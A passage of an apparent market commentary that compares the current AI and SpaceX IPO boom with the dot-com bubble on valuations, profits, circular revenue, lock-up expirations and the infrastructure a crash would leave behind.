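| Value at the offer price | About 30 times sales (median) | About 95 times sales |
| Profits | About 14% of companies made one | Net loss of $4.9 billion in 2025 |
| First-day rise | About 65% (average for all IPOs) | 19% |

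The left-hand column again comes from Ritter's statistics. SpaceX was much older and larger than a typical dot-com company, yet its price-to-sales ratio was about three times as high. The ratio has since fallen to about 30, close to the dot-com median.

SpaceX's age is a little misleading, because the AI business behind much of its valuation dates only from 2023. Anthropic is five years old, like many companies that listed in 2000, and it also loses money under standard accounting rules. The AI companies do therefore resemble the dot-coms in age and profits.

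Unlike many dot-com companies, which had few paying customers, OpenAI takes in about $50 billion a year. However, some of the AI industry's revenue comes from other AI companies that depend on investors' money. At full delivery, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year for computers, almost half of what it raised in its IPO. Telecom equipment makers had a similar problem around 2000. They lent customers the money to buy their products, and lost both the sales and the loans when those customers failed.

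Lock-ups are another similarity. The economists Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson argued in 2003 that internet stocks collapsed partly because lock-ups expired on a huge number of shares, which let more pessimistic holders sell. SpaceX began with an even smaller float than many dot-coms, but it has released its shares in steps, which should soften the effect. Its next large release, on December 8, falls on the first day of a Federal Reserve meeting at which traders see a 95% chance of another rate increase.

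The current boom would also leave less behind after a crash than the 1990s boom did. Telecom companies laid far more fiber-optic cable in the 1990s than anyone needed, but the cable lasted for decades, and later internet companies used it cheaply. AI chips would not stay useful for nearly as long. A satellite would leave nothing for the next owner, whereas a data center on the ground would at least leave a building and a power connection.
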